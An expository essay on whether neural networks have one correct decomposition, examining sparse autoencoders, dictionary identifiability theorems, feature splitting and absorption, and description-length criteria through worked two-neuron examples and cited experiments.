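# Constraints on pluralism about neural network decompositions

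## Network decompositions and the positions in dispute

A neural network performs a long series of arithmetic operations, arranged in layers. Training on data sets the numbers that govern these operations, so nobody specifies in advance what each part of the network is for. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain a network's behaviour by its internal workings. Many of its explanations begin with a decomposition, which describes the network's activations or computation as a set of parts and gives a rule for combining them. The same trained network can be decomposed in many ways, and several decompositions may do well on the usual measures while identifying different parts. Some researchers take this as a sign that nobody has found the right decomposition yet. Pluralists think that more than one may be correct, so they need to explain which decompositions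 are wrong and why.

### Activations, features and dictionaries

For every input, each layer of a network produces a list of numbers, one per neuron, called the layer's activation. This list can be treated as a vector, a point in a space with one dimension per neuron.

Neurons often make poor parts for a decomposition, though they seem the natural choice because engineers built the network from them. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. A common explanation is that a network may represent more features than it has dimensions, so that the features' directions overlap and a single neuron responds to several of them. This is called superposition, and *Feature Superposition in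 Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys it.

Here, a feature is a part that a decomposition posits inside the network, often a direction in activation space. The field uses the word more loosely. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four things called features: single neurons, linear directions, elements of a learned dictionary, and nodes in a circuit. People also use the word for a property of the input, such as a curve in an image. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) recommends the philosophers' distinction between a vehicle, the internal item that carries information, and its content, the external condition it stands for. The dispute about decomposition is primarily about vehicles.

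If features are directions, an activation is a weighted sum of them. A dictionary is a set of directions used for this purpose, and each direction in it is an atom. Bricken and colleagues write the decomposition as

x ≈ b + f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + f₃(x)·d₃ + …

where x is the activation, each d is an atom of length one, each f(x) is the coefficient of that atom on this input, and b is a constant offset. Leaving the offset aside, the activation is approximately the sum of coefficients times atoms.

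A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns such a dictionary. Its first half, the encoder, computes the coefficients by multiplying the activation by a matrix, adding a constant, and replacing every negative result with zero. The second half, the decoder, multiplies each coefficient by its atom and adds up the results. Training adjusts both halves to reduce the squared difference between the original activation and the rebuilt one, plus a penalty on the size of the coefficients, which pushes most of them to zero. The researcher chooses the number of atoms. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 atoms on 8 billion activations from a layer of 512 neurons. The training objective does not measure how the activation affects the rest of the network, so those downstream effects can later serve as a separate check.

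A dictionary describes what an activation consists of, whereas a circuit picks out the components that produce a behaviour. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) defines a circuit as a subgraph of the network's computational graph (a selection of neurons and connections) that contains at least one path from input to output. The obvious way to test a dictionary is to add up the atoms and compare the sum with the activation, while the obvious way to test a circuit is to run it alone and compare its answers with the full network's. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a well-known example, a set of interacting attention heads (components that move information between words) that a language model uses to identify the indirect object of a clause. Researchers now also build circuits whose nodes are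 SAE features instead of neurons or heads, and any doubt about the atoms carries over to those circuits.

There are other ways to decompose a network besides dictionaries and circuits. Shi and colleagues sort the methods for recovering features into four families: probes for a property chosen in advance, sparse dictionaries, replacements that imitate a whole sublayer's computation, and decompositions of the trained weights.

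### One vector, two decompositions

The basic difficulty already appears in a layer of two neurons. Suppose that on some input the activation is (2, 2). The two neuron directions, (1, 0) and (0, 1), rebuild it exactly:

2·(1, 0) + 2·(0, 1) = (2, 2).

So does a single atom along the diagonal, (1/√2, 1/√2), which also has length one:

2√2·(1/√2, 1/√2) = (2, 2).

Both descriptions have zero reconstruction error, but the first has two active parts and the second has one. If the dictionary contains all three atoms, there are infinitely many other exact descriptions, because for any t between 0 and 2, each neuron direction can have coefficient t while the diagonal supplies the remaining (2 − t, 2 − t). Exact reconstruction therefore can't determine which of these sums to use. In an SAE, the encoder determines this, and it is trained with a penalty on the coefficients.

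Further activations do not settle the matter by themselves. A single neuron direction rebuilds (2, 0), while the diagonal must be combined with the direction at right angles to it, (1/√2, −1/√2), to give (1, 1) + (1, −1) = (2, 0). With that second direction, the diagonal pair rebuilds every activation the layer can produce, as the neuron pair does. The pairs differ in how briefly they describe particular activations. If most activations resemble (2, 2) and (3, 3), the diagonal pair gives the shorter description; if most resemble (2, 0) and (0, 3), the neuron pair does. Facts about the network and its inputs can therefore favour one pair, but only given a preference for short descriptions, and that preference needs its own defence.

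Shi and colleagues use the same 45-degree rotation to show that whether a neuron looks polysemantic depends on the coordinate system. If two features lie along the two neuron axes, each neuron carries one of them. After the rotation, each neuron responds to both, although the feature directions are still perpendicular and no information is lost. A neuron that responds to several features therefore doesn't prove that there are more features than dimensions.

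Suppose the first neuron is active on French text and the second on legal text. The activation (2, 2) then has two parts under the neuron pair, French and legal, but only one under the diagonal pair, French legal text. The pairs also differ in what remains after a part is removed. Removing "French" under the neuron pair leaves (0, 2), while removing the only active part under the diagonal pair leaves (0, 0).

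### Incompatible, or only at different levels

Two descriptions of a network can differ without conflicting. An account of how a language model adds numbers does not conflict with an account of how it picks pronouns, and a description of single neurons need not conflict with a description of the larger steps they carry out together. Méloux and colleagues exclude such cases by defining two explanations as incompatible if they have the same explanatory goal and simplification strategy but posit different computational abstractions. A computational abstraction is an algorithm together with a mapping that locates its variables in the network.

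This can happen in two ways. First, the explanations may describe different algorithms. For example, the logical function XOR gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. One can compute it as "at least one, and not both", or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". The two methods always give the same output but use different intermediate steps, and a network that computes XOR might be using either. Second, the explanations may share an algorithm but map it to different parts of the network, so that the step "at least one" corresponds to one group of neurons in one explanation and to a different group in the other.

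By this definition, the neuron pair and the diagonal pair are incompatible as accounts of the layer. Both serve the same goal and use the same kind of simplification, a weighted sum of two perpendicular directions. Neither is a closer view of the other, since each diagonal is a mixture of both neurons and each neuron is a mixture of both diagonals. The two sums don't contradict each other, because both equations are true. A contradiction appears only when someone adds that the directions in one pair, and not those in the other, are the parts with which the network computes. Nearly all of the dispute between monists and pluralists concerns that additional claim.

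*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper that takes its title from a brain-imaging study in which standard statistics found signs of social emotion in a dead fish, offers a more exact way to put this. An interpretability task has three ingredients: a distribution μ of questions about the network, a set E of admissible explanations, and a measure D of error. The score of an explanation e is its average error over the questions,

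L(e) = average over q drawn from μ of D(the network's answer to q, e's answer to q),

and the task is identifiable if exactly one explanation in E has the lowest score, up to symmetries that the researcher has agreed to ignore. Explanatory goal and simplification strategy correspond roughly to μ and E. For the two-neuron layer, let the questions be "what is the activation on this input?", let E contain every pair of perpendicular directions, and let D be squared distance. Then every pair scores zero, at any angle whatever. If the questions also cover what the network outputs after the removal of one part, and each explanation assigns its parts a role from which an answer follows, the scores may separate. One could also declare rotation an acceptable symmetry. That ends the dispute, at the price of giving up any claim about particular directions: what remains is a claim about the plane.

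Real dictionaries are not always so easy to classify. When researchers train a larger SAE on the same activations, a feature from the smaller dictionary often gives way to several narrower ones, an effect known as feature splitting. But the larger dictionary seems to contain more than subdivisions of coarse features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained further SAEs on the atoms of an existing SAE and found that atoms in a larger dictionary often decompose into combinations of atoms from a smaller one. Such an atom is a compound entered as a single item, more like "French legal text" than a subdivision of "French". Dictionaries can also differ for reasons other than size, since separately trained SAEs can disagree on individual features even where, as Hu and colleagues note, the subspaces those features occupy recur.

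### Four positions on one network

The two-neuron layer is enough to state the positions if we add a third pair of directions to the neuron pair and the diagonal pair. The directions in this third pair are perpendicular to each other and rotated 20 degrees from the neurons. They also reconstruct every activation without error.

Monism holds that one decomposition of a network is the correct one. A monist might say that this layer's parts are French and legal text, and that the diagonal is a by-product of the method that found it. In SAE research, the monist hope was to find a canonical set of units, which Leask and colleagues define as "a unique and complete list of atomic features". Their results are evidence against SAEs as a way of finding such a list, but one may still exist, and other methods might find it. Bricken and colleagues asked early on whether models are in some fundamental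 sense composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. They did not choose, but they suggested that features have some existence beyond any single model because similar ones recur in different models.

Pluralism holds that several incompatible decompositions can be correct, while others are wrong. For the layer, a pluralist could hold that the neuron pair and the diagonal pair are both correct and the pair at 20 degrees is wrong. Rejecting the 20-degree pair makes the position interesting but also hard to hold, because exact reconstruction gives no reason to accept rotations of 0 and 45 degrees and reject one of 20.

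"Pluralism" also covers weaker views. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Pluralism* (2021), "competitive" pluralists in the philosophy of science welcome rival explanations only until the right one is found, so they are monists about the eventual explanation. "Compatible" pluralists expect the variety to last, because a complex system has many levels and components, and they hope to integrate the explanations. A common analogy compares models to maps. A road map and a geological map of one region differ because people use them differently, and both can be accurate. The analogy suits models that represent different features of their target, but it is less helpful for models that make conflicting assumptions about the same phenomenon. The diagonal and neuron pairs conflict in this second way, because each is put forward as the layer's parts.

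Instrumentalism holds that a decomposition is a tool for prediction or control and need not describe parts the network has. An instrumentalist would use the diagonal if it helped to suppress French legal text, without worrying about whether the layer has such a part. Current practice has moved somewhat towards this attitude. Neel Nanda, who leads a mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, said in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), that the team had turned from ambitious reverse engineering to work that it can validate on proxy tasks connected to concrete safety goals. This change in research priorities fits instrumentalism but does not commit anyone to it, since a person may believe that networks have definite parts and still think that looking for them is a poor use of time.

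Unrestricted relativism holds that any decomposition is as valid as any other, given suitable standards. For the layer, this means that the pair at 20 degrees is as good as the rest once somebody adopts standards that favour it. Few philosophers defend anything so simple. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that epistemic relativists commonly accept standards of evaluation within a context, and it calls the boundary with pluralism contested and muddy. There is dispute about how far even a developed pluralism such as Hasok Chang's differs from relativism. The extreme version is still useful as a limit, because criteria that do not stop a pluralist from accepting it are too weak.

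*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* agrees with pragmatists that no single explanation of a network is correct and that the appropriate description depends on one's purposes. But once the questions, the admissible explanations and the error measure are fixed, finding the best explanation becomes an objective problem whose solution depends on the network as well as the task. This gives pluralists much of what their position needs, though it does not settle whether the best explanation for a given task describes the network's parts or merely answers the chosen questions well.

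### The case against one true decomposition

Williams and colleagues make the most direct attack on monism in this literature. They challenge what they call the assumption of the One True Decomposition, which they find first in the field's vocabulary. One prominent review refers to "ground truth network features". *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) refers to carving neural networks at their joints, a metaphor that goes back to Plato. The metaphor presupposes that a network has a natural division that stays the same whatever one wants to explain.

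The assumption also affects how researchers interpret their results. Williams and colleagues use feature splitting as their example. The number of features an SAE finds depends on the experimenter's choices, and there is no principle for deciding which level of detail is right. Researchers who expect a unique answer will see this as a failure of the method and look for a better one. Without that expectation, some of the variation may be harmless. Williams and colleagues argue that making the assumption explicit helps separate real empirical obstacles from artefacts of an explanatory scheme.

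Their positive argument draws on the life sciences. Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, organs, cells and molecules, and the mechanisms they find contain other mechanisms. A neuroscientist may treat a neuron's firing as a simple activity of one component, or may ask how the firing works and find a lower-level mechanism of ion channels that open and close. No level is uniquely mechanistic, and lower levels are no more real than higher ones. Which level matters most depends largely on the researcher's purpose, which in interpretability may be to control outputs, to understand how a model generalises, or to detect deception. Williams and colleagues therefore argue that researchers should judge a decomposition by how effectively it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention across research contexts, rather than by how well it mirrors a unique real structure.

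This argument is a persuasive criticism of monist habits, but it does not fully defend pluralism about incompatible decompositions. Nested mechanisms are compatible by Méloux and colleagues' definition, so a description of the ion channels is compatible with a description of the firing neuron. Williams and colleagues also appeal to explanatory pluralism, the view that understanding often requires several cross-cutting models suited to different aims, but a difference in aims also removes the incompatibility. The analogy with biology does not cover the case of the neuron pair and the diagonal pair, which share a goal and a level but have different parts.

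The proposed standard raises a second difficulty. Prediction and intervention are uses of a decomposition, and an instrumentalist would accept both as criteria for judging one. Only the phrase "causal understanding" could add a further requirement, and it does so only if causal understanding involves being right about what is in the network.

### Two demands on the criteria

Researchers can judge decompositions by their fidelity of reconstruction, sparsity, success under causal intervention, and stability when the analysis changes. These criteria must meet two conditions to support pluralism as a distinct position.

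The first is that the criteria must exclude some decompositions because of facts about the network. A rule that every dictionary must have exactly 4,096 atoms excludes nearly all dictionaries, but only because someone chose that number. A better reason to reject the pair at 20 degrees would be that the later layers respond in an orderly way to changes along the neurons and along the diagonals, and respond to changes along that pair only as mixtures of those. If training had produced different later layers, the verdict would have been different, so one way to check a criterion is to change the network and see whether the verdict changes. This check matters in practice. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites work in which SAEs found apparently interpretable features in transformers (the standard architecture of language models) with random weights, which had learned nothing.

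The second demand is that passing the criteria must support a claim about the network beyond the decomposition's usefulness. Suppose the later layers handle French and legal text separately. Subtracting the diagonal part from (2, 2) would still suppress French legal text, because it takes the activation to (0, 0) and so removes both the French and the legal components. The intervention would work even though the description of the parts it relies on is wrong.

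Shi and colleagues distinguish six levels of claim about a feature, which can be used to classify such cases. The first is that the activation carries some information about the feature, and the second is that a stated kind of decoder can read off its value accurately. The third requires recovering the direction itself. The fourth is functional substitution, in which the model behaves as before when the rebuilt activation replaces the original. The fifth requires that intervening on the feature changes behaviour through the claimed pathway, and the sixth that the account predicts the internal and behavioural results of changes it was not fitted to. A level does not always imply the one before it. A feature's value may be readable while its direction remains unidentified, and a substitute that preserves the output need not reproduce the original computation.

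An instrumentalist can accept the fourth level without committing to any claim about the network's parts, because a good substitute is just a good tool. The sixth level is harder to accommodate, but the instrumentalist can still reply that correctly predicting the effects of new interventions is another kind of usefulness. To answer that, a pluralist has to explain why such predictive success is evidence about what the network contains, and do so for two incompatible decompositions at once.

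## Reconstruction fidelity and sparsity

Researchers who train sparse autoencoders want a dictionary's atoms to add up to the original activation, with only a few active at a time. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), an early paper on the method, expresses the hope that for every feature the network has, a dictionary trained this way should contain an atom that points in nearly the same direction. If that hope is sound, anyone who insists on fidelity and sparsity will arrive at the same atoms, which leaves little room for pluralism.

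### Two ways to measure fidelity

The standard measure is explained variance. With x for an activation, x̂ for its reconstruction and x̄ for the average activation,

explained variance = 1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − x̄‖²),

where ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. A perfect reconstruction scores 1. A method that outputs the average activation for every input scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0.

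The behavioural measure is how much the output worsens when x̂ replaces x inside the network and the later layers run. For a language model, this is usually the rise in cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next word. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, report this loss alongside explained variance and the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's whole distribution over next words has moved.

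Explained variance and behavioural measures can disagree badly. Suppose one neuron has a variance of 100 across inputs and another has a variance of 1. A reconstruction that keeps the first neuron exactly and sets the second to its average has an explained variance of 1 − 1/101, or about 0.99. If the later layers depend only on the second neuron, this reconstruction ruins the network's behaviour, while one that keeps only the second neuron leaves the behaviour unchanged despite an explained variance of about 0.01. The behavioural measure is therefore the better guide to what the network uses, though its result depends on the later layers that training happened to produce.

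Explained variance and loss depend on the parts only through their sum, x̂, so two dictionaries that produce the same x̂ score the same on both, even if their atoms differ.

### Why exact reconstruction leaves the parts open

Let D be the matrix whose columns are the atoms, and z the list of coefficients, which the literature calls a code. Exact reconstruction means x = Dz. Now take any invertible matrix A, that is, any square matrix with an inverse A⁻¹ such that AA⁻¹ is the identity. Then

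x = Dz = D(AA⁻¹)z = (DA)(A⁻¹z).

The columns of DA are new atoms and the entries of A⁻¹z are new coefficients. They reconstruct the activation exactly as well as the old ones, and because the same A works for every activation, more data will not distinguish the two dictionaries. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* that the dictionary cannot be identified without a principle for selecting one of the many solutions.

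In the two-neuron layer, D is the neuron pair and A is a rotation. A 45-degree rotation gives the diagonal pair, and a 20-degree rotation gives the pair that the pluralist wanted to reject. A dictionary of 3,200 atoms leaves far more freedom, because A then has 10,240,000 entries and almost any values for them will work.

When there are more atoms than dimensions, the code can also change while the atoms stay fixed. Some non-zero code v satisfies Dv = 0, so z + v reconstructs the activation as well as z does. This is why the coefficients in the three-atom dictionary could shift between the neurons and the diagonal.

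Fidelity does exclude some dictionaries. One that contains only the diagonal atom fails because it cannot rebuild (2, 0). *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, describes the reconstruction term in an SAE's training objective as a guard against sparse labels that do not preserve the original activation. This constraint depends on the network, but it concerns what the atoms cover together and does not determine how they divide it up.

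### Counting active atoms

Sparsity is the usual principle of selection. The plainest measure, L0, counts the non-zero coefficients in a code. L1 adds up their absolute values. An SAE of the original kind minimises

loss = average of (‖x − x̂‖² + λ·L1(z)),

where the number λ sets the price of activity. Each atom must have a fixed length, because otherwise training could lower the penalty just by making the atoms longer and the coefficients smaller.

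The loss uses L1 rather than L0 mainly for practical reasons. L0 changes in jumps, and Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad (2009), in *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals*, note that finding the code with the lowest L0 is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it quickly in general. L1 is convex, so minimizing it is tractable, and this gives the same code as minimizing L0 when the atoms are sufficiently different from one another and a sparse enough code exists. Some newer SAEs drop the L1 penalty and limit the number of nonzero coefficients directly. A TopK SAE, for example, keeps the k largest coefficients on each input and sets the rest to zero.

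Suppose half of the two-neuron layer's activations are (2, 2), half are (2, 0), and coefficients can be negative. The three pairs of directions then score as follows.

| Pair of atoms | Average L0 | Average L1 |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 1.5 | 3.00 |
| Diagonals | 1.5 | 2.83 |
| Rotated 20 degrees | 2 | 3.16 |

Unlike exact reconstruction, sparsity distinguishes between perpendicular pairs. The neurons and the diagonals tie on L0, and every perpendicular pair at another angle does worse, including the one at 20 degrees. This result favors pluralism, but it depends on requiring the atoms to be perpendicular, which SAEs do not do. The slanted pair consisting of (1, 0) and the diagonal (1/√2, 1/√2) is sparser than both of the pairs the pluralist wanted to keep. It needs one atom for each activation, so its average L0 is 1 and its average L1 is 2.41.

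### When a sparse description is unique

Under the right conditions, sparsity leaves only one possible description of an activation, rather than just ranking the alternatives. The condition depends on the spark of the dictionary D, which is the smallest number of its atoms that are linearly dependent, meaning that some combination of them with non-zero coefficients adds up to zero. A code is k-sparse if at most k of its coefficients are non-zero. Bruckstein and colleagues give a short proof that if spark(D) is greater than 2k, no activation has two different k-sparse codes. If an activation had two such codes, y and z, then D(y − z) would be 0, so y − z would have at least spark(D) non-zero entries. But y − z can have at most 2k, since each code contributes at most k.

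In the three-atom dictionary, any two atoms are linearly independent and all three are dependent, so the spark is 3 and the theorem covers codes with one active atom. The point (2, 2) therefore has only one one-atom description, although it can also be described with two atoms. In n dimensions the spark is at most n + 1, and a random dictionary reaches that maximum with probability one.

All this assumes that the dictionary is known. An interpretability researcher has to find the dictionary as well, and this makes uniqueness harder to secure. Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein (2006), in *On the uniqueness of overcomplete dictionaries*, did the pioneering work. As Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, restate the result, it requires both the true dictionary and any rival to have a spark above 2k, and it places four conditions on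 the codes:

- every code has exactly k active atoms;
- every possible set of k atoms is active together in at least k + 1 samples;
- any k + 1 codes with the same active atoms span a space of k dimensions;
- any k + 1 codes with different active atoms span a space of k + 1 dimensions.

The rival dictionary must then be the true one, except for the order and scale of its atoms. Hillar and Sommer removed the conditions on the rival. They showed that, with probability one, every dictionary of the same size that reconstructs the data exactly with k-sparse codes is the true dictionary reordered and rescaled, provided that the true dictionary has a spark above 2k and the data include samples generated from k + 1 randomly drawn codes for each set of k atoms.

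The case k = 2 shows roughly why this works. Enough activations built from atoms 1 and 2 determine a plane, and enough built from atoms 1 and 3 determine another. The two planes meet in a line, which gives the direction of atom 1. A rotated dictionary would have atoms in other directions and would need more than two of them for some activations.

Having (k + 1) samples for every possible set of k active atoms is enough for uniqueness, but with 3,200 atoms and k = 20 this comes to about 10⁵³ samples. Far fewer may be needed. In *Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning*, Cohen and Gillis (2018) found that on the order of r³/(r − k)² samples suffice for a dictionary of r atoms when the data are well spread, which is in the hundreds for r = 100 and k = 20. But their result is for complete dictionaries, whereas superposition requires more atoms than dimensions.

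*Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) cites a proof that if a TopK sparse autoencoder has exact sparsity and zero reconstruction error, its dictionary has a spark above 2k, which makes its features unique up to order and scale.

The theorems might vindicate monism in a limited sense, but they compare only dictionaries with the same number of atoms and the same k, so they give no basis for choosing between a small dictionary and a large one. They also assume that the activations were built as sparse sums. If a network's activations did not arise in that way, there is no original dictionary to recover. Even a unique sparse description describes only the activations, which leaves open whether the later layers use its parts.

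### Two dictionaries with excellent scores

A dictionary can give each activation in a finite collection its own unit-length atom, pointing in exactly that activation's direction. Every reconstruction is then perfect, with an L0 of 1. L1 is also as low as possible, because the absolute coefficients of unit-length atoms that add up to x must sum to at least ‖x‖, by the triangle inequality, and the dedicated atom's coefficient is exactly ‖x‖. This lookup table is therefore optimal by all the measures so far, at least on the stored activations. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) shows that such a solution is among the global optima of the sparse objective once the dictionary is wide enough.

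Nobody would accept a dictionary that memorizes the stored activations as an account of the network's parts. It may fail on new activations, and testing it on held-out data will often reveal this. But every network, even one with random weights, has a dictionary like this that scores perfectly on the stored data. Good fidelity and sparsity on those data alone are therefore no evidence of what training has produced.

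The other example is less extreme but more troubling. Let e1 and e2 be perpendicular unit vectors, and suppose that the activations are e1, e2 and e1 + e2, all equally frequent. A dictionary with the two atoms e1 and e2 uses one atom for each of the first two activations and two for the third, so its average L0 is 4/3. Adding a third unit-length atom in the direction of e1 + e2 lowers the average L0 to 1 and the average L1 from 1.33 to 1.14. Both dictionaries reconstruct the activations perfectly.

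Now suppose that e1 stands for French and e2 for legal text. One part of the later layers adjusts the grammar whenever e1 is present, another adjusts the vocabulary whenever e2 is present, and no part treats French legal text as a special case. The two-atom dictionary describes this arrangement correctly, but sparsity still favours the third atom. It would favour that atom just as much if the later layers did treat French legal text as a special case, because L0, L1 and squared error don't depend on the later layers.

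### A test with known features

Nobody knows the true features of a real network, so Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations from known features. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and formed each activation as a weighted sum of about 20 of them. In one setting, every feature was active with the same probability, 0.00625. In the other, the probabilities ranged from about 1 in 16 down to 1 in 316,000, to imitate the long tail of rare features in language models.

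They then trained four types of SAE with the correct dictionary size and the correct average number of active atoms. TopK limits the number of active atoms on each input. BatchTopK limits the total across a batch, so some inputs can use more atoms than others. JumpReLU learns activation thresholds, and Matryoshka trains nested dictionaries, each of which has to reconstruct the input on its own. For each true feature, they recorded its cosine similarity to the closest atom, which is 1 when their directions match.

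When all features were equally frequent, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka reached an explained variance of about 0.67 but recovered almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had an atom with a similarity above 0.8. TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of the features. When frequencies were unequal, all four types had an explained variance of 0.71, but TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features and the other three recovered between 7 and 9 per cent. Almost all the recovered features were among the most frequent.

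In the second setting, SAEs with the same fidelity and target sparsity differed about fivefold in how many of the true features they recovered, so a researcher who saw only those two scores could not have told which SAE was better. Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its hard limit on the number of active features, which leaves less room for alternative solutions. But they found that this advantage disappears on real language-model activations, where TopK, like the other types, does little better than baselines with partly random components.

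An explained variance of 0.71 leaves 29 per cent of the variance unexplained, so a stricter standard of fidelity might have excluded these dictionaries. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) reports 200 separately initialised training runs on synthetic data in which reconstruction was nearly perfect, yet no run recovered the full dictionary. The typical atom had a cosine similarity of 0.5 to 0.7 with its nearest true feature, below the 0.95 that counted as recovery. However, the codes were about ten times denser than the true ones. Neither experiment contradicts the uniqueness theorems, which require both fidelity and the right sparsity, because the earlier dictionaries had the right sparsity but imperfect fidelity, and Plascencia's had excellent fidelity but the wrong sparsity.

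### Why recovery fails where uniqueness holds in principle

In Korznikov and colleagues' experiment, the true codes were unique given the true dictionary. Random directions in 100 dimensions have a spark of 101, so the theorem covers any activation with up to 50 active features, and the activations had about 20. The existence of a unique answer did not ensure that a training run would find it.

By a rule of thumb from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, the experiment by Korznikov and colleagues was near the limit of what efficient methods can be expected to solve. Barin-Pacela and colleagues cite the rule, which says that the number of dimensions required grows as k·log(m/k) for m features with k active. They estimate 920 dimensions for a million features with 100 active. The same calculation gives about 101 for 3,200 features with 20 active,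 and Korznikov and colleagues used 100. This difficulty cannot be the whole explanation, since TopK solved the equal-frequency version almost completely.

Small errors matter more than the exact theorems suggest. If two atoms are five degrees apart, replacing one with the other introduces an error of less than 1 per cent of the squared length of its contribution, so a slightly imperfect SAE may use either. Spark does not reveal this problem because the atoms are not exactly dependent. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) prove more generally that, for some dictionaries, any continuous sparse encoder that uses all the atoms has an equally accurate rival with different active atoms. To rule this out, they require that atoms which occur together be nearly perpendicular, and that no two atoms always occur together, since the data could not then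 show that they are two features rather than one.

The encoder is another possible cause of the gap. Finding a sparse code is a hard search problem, and an SAE's encoder uses only one matrix multiplication and a threshold. Nelson and colleagues list this among the main obstacles to applying the classical theory. Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept the dictionary that an SAE had learned and replaced the encoder with an iterative algorithm that searches for the best code on each input, but this did not close the gap. When they gave the same algorithm the true dictionary, recovery was nearly perfect, even for combinations of features absent from the training data. The problem was that the learned atoms pointed in the wrong directions. Classical dictionary learning found better atoms on small problems but also failed on large ones.

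Averaging the loss also favors frequent features. In the unequal-frequency setting, the most common features appeared about 20,000 times as often as the rarest, so they counted about 20,000 times as much in the average error. An SAE can ignore the rare features with little increase in its loss. The same bias would affect a real network, where a rare feature may be the one a safety researcher most wants to find.

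SAEs can distort even common features. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) shows that a feature's recovered value shrinks as the feature overlaps more with others, and that in severe cases the feature vanishes. In its example, a true feature has a value of 1.0 and should be the strongest on the input, but another feature has the highest value in the SAE's code, at 0.5.

In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built larger synthetic data sets with correlated and hierarchical features, which are harder to handle than random independent ones. They again found that reconstruction quality diverged from the quality of the individual atoms. They argue that an SAE that fails on activations built as sums of features has little hope of working on a language model, where that structure is only a hypothesis. This seems right, but it counts only against current SAEs as a way to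 find the true dictionary, and a better algorithm might still find it.

### Splitting and absorption

Some failures would occur even with a perfect algorithm. The best known is feature splitting in larger dictionaries. Dorrell cites a feature for base64 text (a way of writing binary data in ordinary characters) that splits into separate features for digits, letters and ASCII characters in base64. Feature absorption is a related effect within a single dictionary. A feature for words that start with S is active on most such words but not on "short", because "short" has its own feature, which also represents that the word starts with S.

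The arithmetic is the same as for French legal text. Suppose that a dog produces the activation e1 and a labrador produces e1 + e2, where e2 represents what distinguishes labradors from other dogs. A natural dictionary has an atom for dogs, e1, and an atom for labradors, e2. Both activate on a labrador, giving an L0 of 2 and an L1 of 2. If the labrador atom instead points in the direction of e1 + e2, it alone can reconstruct the labrador activation, with an L0 of 1 and an L1 of 1.41. The reconstruction is unchanged, but the dog atom no longer activates on labradors.

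Dorrell generalises this. In an optimal dictionary, no feature turns on only while another is active, unless the two point in exactly the same direction. Since every labrador is a dog, "dog" and "labrador" can't both be features in such a dictionary. It instead has mutually exclusive categories, such as "labrador" and "dog other than a labrador". Dorrell checked 14 million pairs of features in an SAE trained on the language model GPT-2 small and found no violations. Violations did appear when Dorrell applied the same SAE to code or to French or German text, which it had not been trained on.

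The absence of hierarchical features from the dictionary doesn't show that GPT-2 has none. The training objective rules them out, so they would be absent whether or not the network had them. Williams and colleagues propose that some feature splitting may be harmless variation among equally good descriptions. That may be so, but these variations come from how L1 penalizes activity. A pluralist who counts each of them as a correct decomposition is therefore using the training objective to determine which decompositions are correct.

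With enough atoms, splitting can continue until every direction in which the data lie has its own atom, which is the lookup table again. The penalty λ stops the process earlier, because an extra atom no longer lowers the total loss once every remaining error has a length of at most λ/2. But the researcher chooses λ, and therefore determines where the features stop splitting.

### Charging for the dictionary

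Sparsity counts the atoms in use and ignores how many others the dictionary contains. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose to count both by measuring description length, the number of bits needed to send the activations to somebody else within a fixed tolerance for error. The sender transmits the dictionary once, and then for each activation says which atoms are active and how strongly. If D now stands for the number of atoms and B for the number of bits per coefficient, the cost per activation is at most roughly

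L0 × (B + log₂ D),

since picking one atom out of D takes log₂ D bits. A larger dictionary usually lowers L0 but makes each choice of atom more expensive.

For a published SAE on GPT-2, with 65 active atoms out of 25,000 and 7 bits per coefficient, the formula gives 1,405 bits. Sending the 768 neuron values directly takes 5,376 bits. This comparison somewhat overstates the SAE's advantage, because its reconstructions capture only 93 per cent of the variance.

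Ayonrinde and colleagues also calculate a description length of 13,993 bits for the extreme case in which every possible sequence of 128 tokens has its own atom. That figure appears to come from multiplying B by log₂ D, whereas the formula adds them. The sum is about 2,006 bits, which is still more than the SAE uses, so their conclusion holds. But by the same formula, a lookup table for a finite data set would take far fewer bits. With a billion stored activations, it would take about 37 bits, 30 to choose an atom and 7 for its coefficient.

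Description length excludes the lookup table, provided that it includes the bits needed to send the dictionary. Each atom in the table is a list of 768 numbers that takes 5,376 bits to send, as many as the activation itself, and is used for only one activation. The ordinary SAE's dictionary takes about 134 million bits, which over a billion activations is roughly a seventh of a bit per activation. The lookup table needs so many more bits because its atoms capture no pattern that recurs across activations.

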